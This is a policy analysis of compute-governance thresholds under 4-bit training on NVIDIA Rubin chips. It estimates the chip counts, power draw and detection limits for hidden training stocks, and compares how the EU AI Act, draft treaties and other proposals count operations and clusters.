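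A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 15 times the training compute of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The loss gap was small at that model's scale, so 4-bit training would probably work for the larger run too, and companies may already have done it without publishing. Basing a treaty on the assumption that it wouldn't work would be a considerable risk.

### How training stays stable with so few digits

A 4-bit number in NVFP4 can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Suppose the largest number in a group of 16 is 0.03. The chip divides every number in the group by a shared scaling factor, here 0.005, so 0.03 becomes 6. Another number in the group, 0.012, becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2. Multiplying 2 by 0.005 gives 0.010, close to the original 0.012.

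Now suppose one number in the group is 0.6. The scaling factor has to be 0.1, so 0.012 becomes 0.12, which rounds to zero. Such outliers are the main danger in 4-bit training. Small groups limit the damage to 15 neighbours, and a second scaling factor for the whole matrix keeps the group factors within range. For the multiplications that calculate updates to the model, NVIDIA's method also mixes the numbers in each group by adding and subtracting them. This spreads an outlier over the whole group, and the mixing cancels out when the chip multiplies the two matrices.

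Rounding can also introduce a steady bias. Ordinary rounding turns 2.25 into 2 every time, so a small but consistent push on a parameter would disappear. With stochastic rounding, the chip rounds 2.25 up to 3 a quarter of the time and down to 2 otherwise, so the average is correct. NVIDIA uses this for gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change.

Some steps need more precision than FP4. NVIDIA found that training broke down when every layer's main multiplications used FP4, and that the last few layers were the most sensitive. It therefore recommends keeping about 15% of the network in BF16 or FP8. The master copy of the parameters stays in 32-bit format, and most of the attention calculation uses 16 bits or more.

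These exceptions take up a large share of the time because they run much more slowly. In NVIDIA's test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the last four of 32 layers, or one-eighth of the model, used BF16. Suppose all the matrix arithmetic would take 1 unit of time in BF16. On a GB200, the one-eighth kept in BF16 takes 0.125 units, and the rest, which runs four times as fast, takes about 0.219. The total is about 0.344 units, so the speedup is about 2.9 times instead of 4, before counting any time lost to communication or memory.

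The penalty is larger on Rubin, whose NVFP4 peak is 8.75 times its BF16 peak. The same split takes 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.225 units, a 4.4-fold speedup. Even if nothing else slowed the chip, utilisation could not exceed about 51% of the NVFP4 peak. Running the sensitive layers in FP8 would raise that limit to about 89%, so developers have a strong reason to move them out of BF16.

### Rubin's measured gain over earlier chips

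MLPerf Training is the best public test of Rubin's 3.5-fold peak advantage over the GB200 and of the fourfold saving in chips that NVIDIA projects. This benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy. Rubin first appeared in version 6.1, on 16 November 2026.

| Comparison | Rubin's advantage per chip | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
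| Peak speed, against GB200 | 3.5 times | NVFP4, no losses |
| NVIDIA's projection, against GB200 | 4 times | Mixture of experts with 10 trillion parameters; 100 trillion tokens in one month |
| MLPerf, DeepSeek-V3, against GB300 | 1.9 times | 1,024 chips each, same round |
| MLPerf, six other tests, against GB300 | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 64 to 128 chips |
| MLPerf, DeepSeek-V3, against GB200 | 3.1 times | 256 chips each, rounds five months apart |

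NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubins trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03. Rubin was therefore 1.9 times as fast, fairly close to the 2.3 times that their peak NVFP4 speeds suggest. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that 256 Rubins took 16 minutes. The GB200 took 49.4 minutes in June, but this comparison is less reliable because some of the 3.1-fold gain must come from five months of better software.

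The projected fourfold saving is possible. If both chips use the same number format, utilisation needs to be only 14% higher on Rubin than on the GB200. More memory and power have already raised the GB300's speed on a mixture-of-experts model by twice that much. But NVIDIA does not give the number formats, and no published run is close to the size of the run NVIDIA describes. MLPerf runs also last only minutes, so they don't include the failures and restarts that occur over months of training.

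### Rubins needed for 10^26 FLOP

The count of 460 Rubins assumed 40% utilisation in NVFP4. At lower utilisation, a 180-day run needs proportionally more.

| Format | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 920 | 610 | 460 |
| FP8 | 1,840 | 1,220 | 920 |
| BF16 | 8,040 | 5,360 | 4,020 |

No NVFP4 result in NVIDIA's tables reaches 30% of peak, and none covers Rubin. Multiplying measured GB300 speeds by Rubin's gains in MLPerf gives a rough estimate of Rubin's speed. For a dense model like Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300's 3,575 trillion FLOP/s times a gain of 1.6 is about 5,700 trillion FLOP/s, or 16% of Rubin's NVFP4 peak. At that speed, about 1,100 Rubins could perform 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, the same method gives about 3,200 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which raises the number needed to about 2,000.

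The H100's measured speed on Llama implies about 7,800 chips, seven times the estimate for Rubin. So the number of chips needed still falls a lot, even though peak speeds overstate actual training speeds, by a factor of about 2.5 in this case. That gap will probably shrink as software for Rubin improves. NVIDIA has already cut Rubin's times on three of the benchmarks with newer software, in reruns outside the official results. Inspectors who plan around 2,000 chips could find within a year or two that half as many are enough, so 460 is the more cautious figure.

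### The delay before new chips reach buyers

All these counts assume the developer can get Rubins. NVIDIA launched the chip in January 2026 for delivery in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. NVIDIA was still increasing production in the middle of the year. By mid-November, cloud companies were offering Rubin systems worldwide, but the largest MLPerf runs that month, with 10,240 chips, used GB300s and GB200s.

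Someone hiding chips may have to wait longer for new ones, because early supplies go mostly to large customers with public orders. A secret stock built up over several years would also contain many older chips. Instead of 7,800 H100s, a developer might have 3,900 H100s and 560 Rubins, which would have the same total speed if the two types could share the work without extra losses. The count for the newest chip is therefore a lower bound on the size of a hidden stock. The delay between a chip's launch and its wide availability helps inspectors for only about a year per generation.

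## How rules count operations, chips and cluster speed

The figure of 460 Rubins for 10^26 FLOP depends on two counting conventions. It counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and a Rubin as one chip although it contains two large dies. If a rule weighted operations by the bit length of their numbers and counted each die as a chip, the same threshold would take about 3,700 chips. A law or treaty has to settle both points before an inspector can convert its threshold into a number of chips.

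### Whether a 4-bit operation counts in full

In the EU, low-precision operations count toward the training-compute threshold. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition doesn't specify a number of bits, so it covers both NVFP4 and BF16 operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that developers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the digital-policy site CADE.

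Read literally, the Act's definition leaves out integer arithmetic, while California's law covers "integer or floating-point operations". The omission could matter for older chips such as the A100, which handles 8-bit integers at twice its BF16 speed. It hardly matters for Rubin, which performs only about 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, a sixteenth of its BF16 speed.

A developer could still undercount by mixing formats in the Commission's hardware formula. Suppose 460 Rubins train in NVFP4 for 180 days at 40% utilisation and perform 10^26 FLOP. If the developer enters Rubin's BF16 peak and keeps utilisation at 40%, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the EU threshold. The guidelines explain how to average peak speeds across different types of chip, but not across formats on the same chip. The Commission's other approximation, six times parameters times tokens, gives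 the same result whatever the format, so a regulator can use it to check the hardware figure.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a more complex rule. A developer counts either the raw operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not define equivalence, but weighting by bit length is the natural reading. On that reading, 10^24 operations with 4-bit numbers are equivalent to 2.5 × 10^23 with 16-bit numbers. The raw count is higher, so the developer gets no discount for using shorter numbers. With 32-bit numbers the equivalent is higher, so 5 × 10^23 operations count as 10^24. Modern training does nearly all its arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, so this rule and the EU's give almost the same totals.

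Rules differ more over which operations count as part of a training run. The Commission includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations and the repeated calculations that some runs do to save memory. It also excludes training the larger "parent" model that a smaller model learns from in distillation. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts that training.

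Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to distill a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Aguirre would count both, for a total of 2.1 × 10^25, while the Commission would count about 10^24 plus any compute the larger model used to generate training data. The developer needs only enough chips for the distillation, so under the EU's method anyone with access to a large existing model can produce a capable smaller one on a small cluster and stay below the threshold.

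### Weighting operations by bit length

A lawmaker who wanted the number of chips needed to reach the threshold to fall more slowly could count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. The table gives the chips needed for 10^26 FLOP under both methods, again assuming 180 days at 40% utilisation.

| Chip and format | All operations equal | Weighted by bit length |
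|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 51,500 | 51,500 |
| H100, BF16 | 16,250 | 16,250 |
| H100, FP8 | 8,120 | 16,250 |
| GB200, FP4 | 1,610 | 6,430 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 920 | 1,840 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 460 | 1,840 |

If operations are weighted by bit length, the number of chips needed falls 28-fold from the A100 to Rubin, instead of 112-fold. A developer using H100s or GB200s would then gain nothing from shorter formats, because those chips only double their speed each time the bit length halves. On Rubin, switching from BF16 to FP8 would still cut the number of chips by more than half, because the chip's speed more than quadruples.

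Weighting operations by bit width would be a mistake, though, if the threshold is meant to identify capable models. Training in NVFP4 made Nemotron 3 Ultra only slightly worse, so a 4-bit operation contributes nearly as much to the finished model as a 16-bit one, and certainly more than the quarter that weighting would give it. A developer could perform 4 × 10^26 operations in NVFP4 without exceeding a weighted threshold of 10^26.

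The higher chip count would also falsely reassure inspectors, because the same 460 Rubins could still train the same model in 180 days, but the run would legally count as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would also have to check how much of the arithmetic used each number format, since 4-bit runs keep some layers in longer formats. They couldn't work this out from the number of parameters and tokens.

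### Dies, packages and racks

An inspector can count packages, the units that NVIDIA sells as single chips, by looking inside a server. To count dies, the inspector usually has to rely on the maker's description, because the dies are inside the package.

The choice of unit can cause confusion even when everyone is honest. NVIDIA renamed its Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72 but left the hardware essentially unchanged. The company gave the rack's FP8 training speed as 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2025, and the current specifications imply 1.26 × 10^18. An inspector who compared a 2025 purchase plan for 144 processors with a 2026 delivery record for 72 might conclude that half of them were missing.

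Scher and colleagues define AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations" and leave a more precise definition to an annex. Since an integrated circuit is normally a single die, a literal reader would count each two-die Rubin package as two chips. Their treaty requires every party to submit a register of the type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. If one government listed dies and another listed packages, their registers would differ by a factor of two for identical equipment, or by a factor of four for the planned four-die version of Rubin.

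Treaties can avoid most of this problem by limiting total speed instead of the number of chips. If a package contains two dies, each with half the package's speed, the total is the same whether they count as one chip or two.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent as their unit of speed. They define it as either 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is peak throughput in trillions of FLOP/s times the bit length of the numbers.

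For the H100, both definitions give the same answer by design. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 in FP16 and almost the same in FP8, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. The GB200 has a TPP of 40,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits, so it is worth about 2.5 H100s by either definition.

Rubin breaks the pattern because its TPP depends on the number format. It is 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 in BF16, but 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 in FP8 and 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 in NVFP4. NVIDIA widened only the circuits for short numbers, so the chip equals about 4 H100s by 16-bit speed and nearly 9 by its best TPP. The earlier GB300 has a smaller gap, with a TPP of 40,000 in FP8 and 60,000 in NVFP4.

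A full rack of 72 Rubins is equivalent to 291 H100s by 16-bit speed or 637 by TPP. Anyone who gives a Rubin cluster's size in H100-equivalents needs to state which measure they used.

### Testing the limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The treaty would require owners to declare any set of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, and to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could enforce a much lower limit.

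| Test | Limit | One Rubin | Rubins that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 15,824 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| TPP | 253,184 | 140,000 | 1.8 |
| Memory (GB) | 1,280 | 288 | 4.4 |

The 16-bit test allows three Rubins, since four slightly exceed its limit. The TPP test allows one, and the memory test allows four. Under the draft, computing capacity is "based on the sum of per-chip TPP", so two Rubins should be enough to require a declaration. But the draft does not specify which number format to use for TPP, so an owner who chose BF16 could keep three without declaring them.

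Memory gives a looser limit than TPP because it has grown more slowly than 8-bit and 4-bit speed. A Rubin has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100 and 8.8 times its TPP. Scher and colleagues included the memory test to prevent developers from splitting a run among many small undeclared sites. The simplest way to split a run is to keep a full copy of the model at each site. The parameters of a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra would take about 1,100 GB in 16-bit form, before counting the other data training needs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets almost the same limit but has no memory test.

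The difference between one Rubin and three matters because the limit is supposed to make illegal training impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running FP8 at 50% utilisation would take two years to reach their 10^24 FLOP ceiling. The next table applies the same utilisation to Rubin in NVFP4. It also includes 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit further training of models that existed before the treaty.

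| Largest undeclared set | Days to 10^23 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, FP8 | 73 | 731 |
| 1 Rubin (TPP test) | 66 | 661 |
| 3 Rubins (16-bit speed test) | 22 | 220 |
| 4 Rubins (memory test alone) | 17 | 165 |

The TPP test preserves most of the two-year delay. Under the 16-bit test, the delay would shrink to about seven months, but today's software is too slow for that. At 5,700 trillion FLOP/s, the earlier estimate for a dense model on Rubin, three chips would need about 680 days. The limit was always weak against further training of existing models, many of which are free to download. Even 16 H100s could pass 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks.

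TPP is also flawed because it gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, while the treaty's ceiling counts both in full. Six GB200s are within the TPP limit, but in FP4 at 50% utilisation they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 386 days, about half the time that 16 H100s would take in FP8. Rubin chips avoid this result only because two exceed the limit and owners cannot buy a fraction of a chip.

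Measuring clusters by raw operations per second in their fastest format would fix the mismatch. Sixteen H100s perform 31,700 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, and one Rubin performs 35,000 trillion in NVFP4, so owners would have to declare even a single Rubin. They would also have to do so under TPP if the treaty's technical body lowered the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues suggest might become necessary. Anyone who owned even one Rubin would then have to place it in a monitored facility.

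### Limits on cluster speed

Several proposals combine a limit on total FLOP with a limit on how fast a cluster can run. The pair implies a minimum training time. A cluster of N chips with peak throughput P has a total speed of N × P. If a rule caps this at S, the formula N × P × u × T = C becomes:

**T = C / (S × u)**

When a rule caps the speed of the whole cluster, faster chips mean that fewer fit under the cap, but a cluster at the cap takes just as long to reach the threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster running at that speed would take 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach their ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

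| Rule | Total FLOP | Cluster FLOP/s | Time at full speed | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 116 days | 289 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^20 | 12 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years to 10^24 FLOP is the equivalent figure for their plan, at half speed in FP8.

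Only the first row describes a real minimum training time. The chapter *How to not build AGI* in *Keep the Future Human* applies Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s to running a finished model, so the cap would produce the 116-day minimum only if governments extended it to training clusters. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, says Executive Order 14110 required reports on single data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s. The order did not cap speed, so the owner of a larger data centre could legally train faster after reporting it.

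Miotti and Aguirre each add a lower tier with the same ratio of training compute to cluster speed as their higher tier. ControlAI, a campaign group, describes a matching version of Miotti's, which requires licences for training above 10^25 FLOP and for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s. An unlicensed data centre would need at least 3.2 years to reach the training threshold. In Aguirre's plan, developers must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission from a remote authority. A cluster at that speed would again take 116 days to reach the training threshold.

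A cluster-speed threshold and a training-compute threshold give no protection if they are badly matched. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, gives 10^20 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP as examples of figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

The next table gives the largest number of chips that fit under each speed limit.

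| Cluster limit (FLOP/s) | H100s, BF16 | Rubins, BF16 | Rubins, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (Miotti, licence) | 101 | 25 | 2 |
| 10^18 (Aguirre, permission) | 1,011 | 250 | 28 |
| 10^19 (Miotti, prohibition) | 10,100 | 2,500 | 285 |
| 10^20 (Aguirre; Executive Order 14110) | 101,000 | 25,000 | 2,857 |

One Rubin rack would exceed Miotti's licensing limit in any format. It would exceed Aguirre's permission limit in FP8 or NVFP4, but not in BF16. The planned Japanese site with 27,500 Rubins would exceed even 10^20 FLOP/s in BF16.

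A speed limit needs a stated number format just as a FLOP threshold does, as the two Rubin columns show. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's B200s, which are close relatives of the GB200. The H100 figure matches that chip's 16-bit speed, but the B200 figure matches the B200's 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, the limit would allow roughly 400 B200s.

Whether the formula is independent of the chip also depends on the number format used to measure speed. If inspectors measured clusters by BF16 speed, a developer could connect 25,000 Rubins under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s and then train in NVFP4 at up to 8.75 × 10^20. The minimum time to 10^27 FLOP would drop from 116 days to 13, and Miotti's 3.2 years would become 132 days. To keep the intended delay, inspectors would have to measure each chip in its fastest format and update the measurement when a new chip offers a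 faster format.

### Clusters that escape the limit

A speed limit also depends on what counts as one cluster. Ten clusters of 10^19 FLOP/s each, training a single model together, would cut Miotti's minimum from 3.2 years to 116 days, ignoring losses from communication. Fenwick warns that advances in training across several sites could let developers avoid rules written for single data centres. Scher and colleagues define a cluster more broadly, to include chips in the same place, chips in separate machines with more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between them, and any chips networked to work on a task together. The last category includes chips joined by slow long-distance links, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were cooperating.

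The more serious weakness is that a speed limit restricts only the clusters that authorities know about. In a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips and check how they are connected. A government that secretly assembled 2,857 Rubins would face no limit on adding more, and doubling the number would halve the training time.

Aguirre proposes building the limit into the chips. Each chip could connect only to other chips on a list it stores, which would cap the size of a cluster even in a building that inspectors had never visited. He says software updates could add some of this to existing chips, but a robust version would require changes to later generations. Chips already in secret stocks would not receive the updates, so a verification regime would still have to find them.

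## The smallest hidden stock that must be detectable

The smallest violating stock is the fewest undeclared chips that could cross a training-compute threshold within a stated time. Inspectors can enforce the threshold if, and only if, they can reliably find any hidden stock of that size or larger. For 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, this is about 16,250 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or as few as 460 Rubins using 4-bit numbers. Public evidence suggests that a site with 460 Rubins would be too small to find from satellite images or electricity records.

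### What determines the size of the stock

The usual formula for chip counts gives the size of the stock. Treaty drafters choose the threshold, and inspectors have to estimate the other terms. A cautious inspector assumes the violator has the best chip on the market, trains in its fastest usable number format and achieves good utilisation. The length of the run here is the time the chips can operate before someone finds and stops them.

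The table assumes 40% utilisation, with counts below 100 rounded up to whole chips.

| Threshold | Chip and format | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | H100, BF16 | 3,250 | 1,625 | 802 | 401 |
| 10^25 | Rubin, BF16 | 804 | 402 | 198 | 100 |
| 10^25 | Rubin, FP8 | 184 | 92 | 46 | 23 |
| 10^25 | Rubin, NVFP4 | 92 | 46 | 23 | 12 |
| 10^26 | H100, BF16 | 32,500 | 16,250 | 8,020 | 4,010 |
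| 10^26 | Rubin, BF16 | 8,040 | 4,020 | 1,980 | 991 |
| 10^26 | Rubin, FP8 | 1,840 | 920 | 453 | 227 |
| 10^26 | Rubin, NVFP4 | 920 | 460 | 227 | 113 |

A violator needs 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP if it can stay hidden for only three months, but 113 Rubins are enough if it trains in NVFP4 and stays hidden for two years. Inspectors therefore cannot work out from a treaty's threshold alone how small a stock they must be able to detect. With current software, the 180-day figure for Rubin would probably be 1,100 to 2,000 chips instead of 460.

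Inspectors have the most control over how long a hidden cluster runs before it is detected. Scher and colleagues set deadlines for bringing clusters under monitoring after their treaty takes effect: the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, day 10 for those above 1,000, day 100 for those above 100, and two years for all others above 16. These deadlines are close to the times H100s would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, using FP8 at 50% utilisation. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days, one of 100 about 117 days, and one of 16 would need two years.

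The deadlines work only for the smallest clusters in each size range. Ninety H100s have a two-year deadline but could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in 130 days. Faster chips make the problem worse. Twelve Rubins count as about 106 H100-equivalents by total processing performance, so their deadline is 100 days. In NVFP4 at 50% utilisation, they could reach the limit in 55 days. With current software they would probably need about 170 days, so for now the deadline would still come first.

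### What inspectors can find today

An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is usually outside, where a satellite can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimates mainly on this equipment. They judge that inspectors could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

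| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Commercial buildings of all kinds |

A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore a reason to investigate.

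At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator no longer needs cooling towers and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on the ground next to the building. A fifth of American commercial floor space is in buildings with some kind of central chiller. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. Its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings, so the much finer detail in aerial photographs doesn't help either.

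Electricity records also become less useful as the hidden stock gets smaller. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. That is probably an undercount, and inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, but a government could still check a list of that length. At 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses with similar loads. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power does not appear in the utility's records.

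The figure of 10 MW also has some experimental support. Joshua Clymer built a program that detects data centres in satellite images. In his test sample, it detected every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to determine the limit precisely, and since the largest of them was only 3.2 MW, the program might well detect a data centre of 6 or 7 MW.

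The result also does not include a false-alarm rate. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred would flag 10,000 in a search of a million, and inspectors would have to rule out each of them by other means.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single public analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also assume that nobody is hiding a facility. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

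Even 10 MW may be too low a detection limit for a search that starts without leads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, says satellite photographs work best for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It recommends using them to follow construction at known sites and warns against relying on them to find new ones. Even very large data centres can look like generic industrial buildings, some of Amazon's designs show no clear cooling equipment, and smaller data centres often occupy part of an existing building.

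Clymer's result and this assessment are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than searching a whole country for one. The assessment also covers only ordinary commercial photographs. Thermal images might reveal more, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

Scher and colleagues give similar limits from their own judgement. They call data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In an earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic. They think a determined state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it could get them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500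 American homes.

The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because the later one assumes that inspectors have far more than satellites. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues rate each method of international verification by cluster size. They rate satellite and aerial images as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no use at 100. They rate power monitoring as no use at 1,000, but supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful down to 16.

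Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go further and treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a capable state could get around them. To find undeclared data centres, they would rely more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, intelligence agencies and records of each chip's movements. Efforts to avoid satellites can also make these methods more effective, because a government that built a data centre in an unusual place would need specialist contractors, any of whom might talk.

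Whistleblowing's effectiveness depends on how many people know about a project. Papers on well-known models list many contributors: 287 for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project with a few hundred chips would need fewer people to build and maintain its data centre, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers needed as well. A government could choose the remaining staff for their loyalty.

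Their proposals cover only "large-scale computing", which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They deliberately do not tie this definition to the chips of any one year. It would exclude the smallest stock of Rubins that could violate a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Two thousand Rubins running for 180 days in NVFP4 at 40% utilisation would perform 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

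A stock may also be split among several sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They expect satellites and intelligence work to reveal another state's investment in chips and power only in broad terms.

### Power falls more slowly than the number of chips

Detection limits depend mostly on power, so the table converts the 180-day stocks for 10^26 FLOP into megawatts. It assumes 1 kW for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, the same figure Koopmanschap and Barten use to equate 10,000 H100s with 10 MW. For Rubin, NVIDIA says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 chips, or 2.5 kW per chip, counting the whole facility's power.

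| Chip and format | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 16,250 | 16 MW |
| H100, FP8 | 8,120 | 8 MW |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,020 | 10 MW |
| Rubin, FP8 | 920 | 2.3 MW |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 460 | 1.2 MW |

These figures are rough. At the 1.2 kW per H100 that Scher and Thiergart use, the figure in the first row would be about 20 MW. A small improvised site would probably use more power per Rubin than NVIDIA's large, carefully designed one.

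Switching from H100s in BF16 to Rubins in NVFP4 cuts the number of chips 35-fold but power only 14-fold, because each Rubin uses two and a half times as much electricity. A developer who switches to Rubins but stays with BF16 needs a quarter as many chips but reduces power by less than 40%, and the site would still draw 10 MW, which is at the limit of detection. Most of the reduction in power therefore comes from shorter number formats. Even at the slower speeds estimated for current software, the 1,100 to 2,000 Rubins needed would draw only about 3 to 5 MW.

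The difference matters because some inspection methods depend on power and others on the number of chips. Chips that draw 10 MW in total need roughly the same cooling towers, transformers and power lines whether there are 10,000 of them or 4,000. Satellite images, heat measurements and electricity records therefore become less effective only as fast as the power needed falls. Chip registries, sales records and smuggling investigations become less effective sooner, because the number of chips needed falls faster than the power.

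Stating the limits of physical detection in megawatts is therefore safer than stating them in H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 MW. If inspectors measure by 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents could also be 2,470 Rubins, which draw about 6 MW. If they measure by total processing performance, they could be 1,130 Rubins, which draw less than 3 MW. A reader told that inspectors can find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents might wrongly conclude that inspectors could find all three sites.

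Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working. Their analysis does not depend on the type of chip, so they do not calculate how faster hardware moves this point, but the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose inspectors find every site above 10 MW and none below. The next table shows how much training a site just under that limit could do in 180 days at 40% utilisation.

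| Chip and format | Chips in 10 MW | FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 10,000 | 6 × 10^25 |
| H100, FP8 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 4,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 4,000 | 8.7 × 10^26 |

Inspectors relying on physical detection alone could have enforced a threshold of 10^26 FLOP against H100s in BF16, because the violator would have needed a site of more than 10 MW. They could not enforce it against Rubins in FP8 or NVFP4, and they already could not enforce thresholds of 10^24 or 10^25 against H100s. Only the loosest proposed limit, 10^27, exceeds every figure in the table, and Rubins in NVFP4 would pass it after about 207 days. If inspectors could only find sites above 50 MW, a hidden site could do five times as much training.

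Energy efficiency will probably keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The figures here imply that, over the four years between the H100 and Rubin, it grew by a factor of 1.1 a year for a developer who stays with BF16, 1.4 for one who stays with FP8 and 1.9 for one who moves from BF16 to NVFP4. The last rate includes a one-off gain from switching to a shorter number format, so satellites' ability to detect hidden chips may decline more slowly in future than it did over these four years.

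### The stock compared with the world's supply of chips

Records can in principle reveal a stock of any size, because a serial number identifies a single chip, but they would have to be extremely complete. According to the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, in a project that covered only large facilities.

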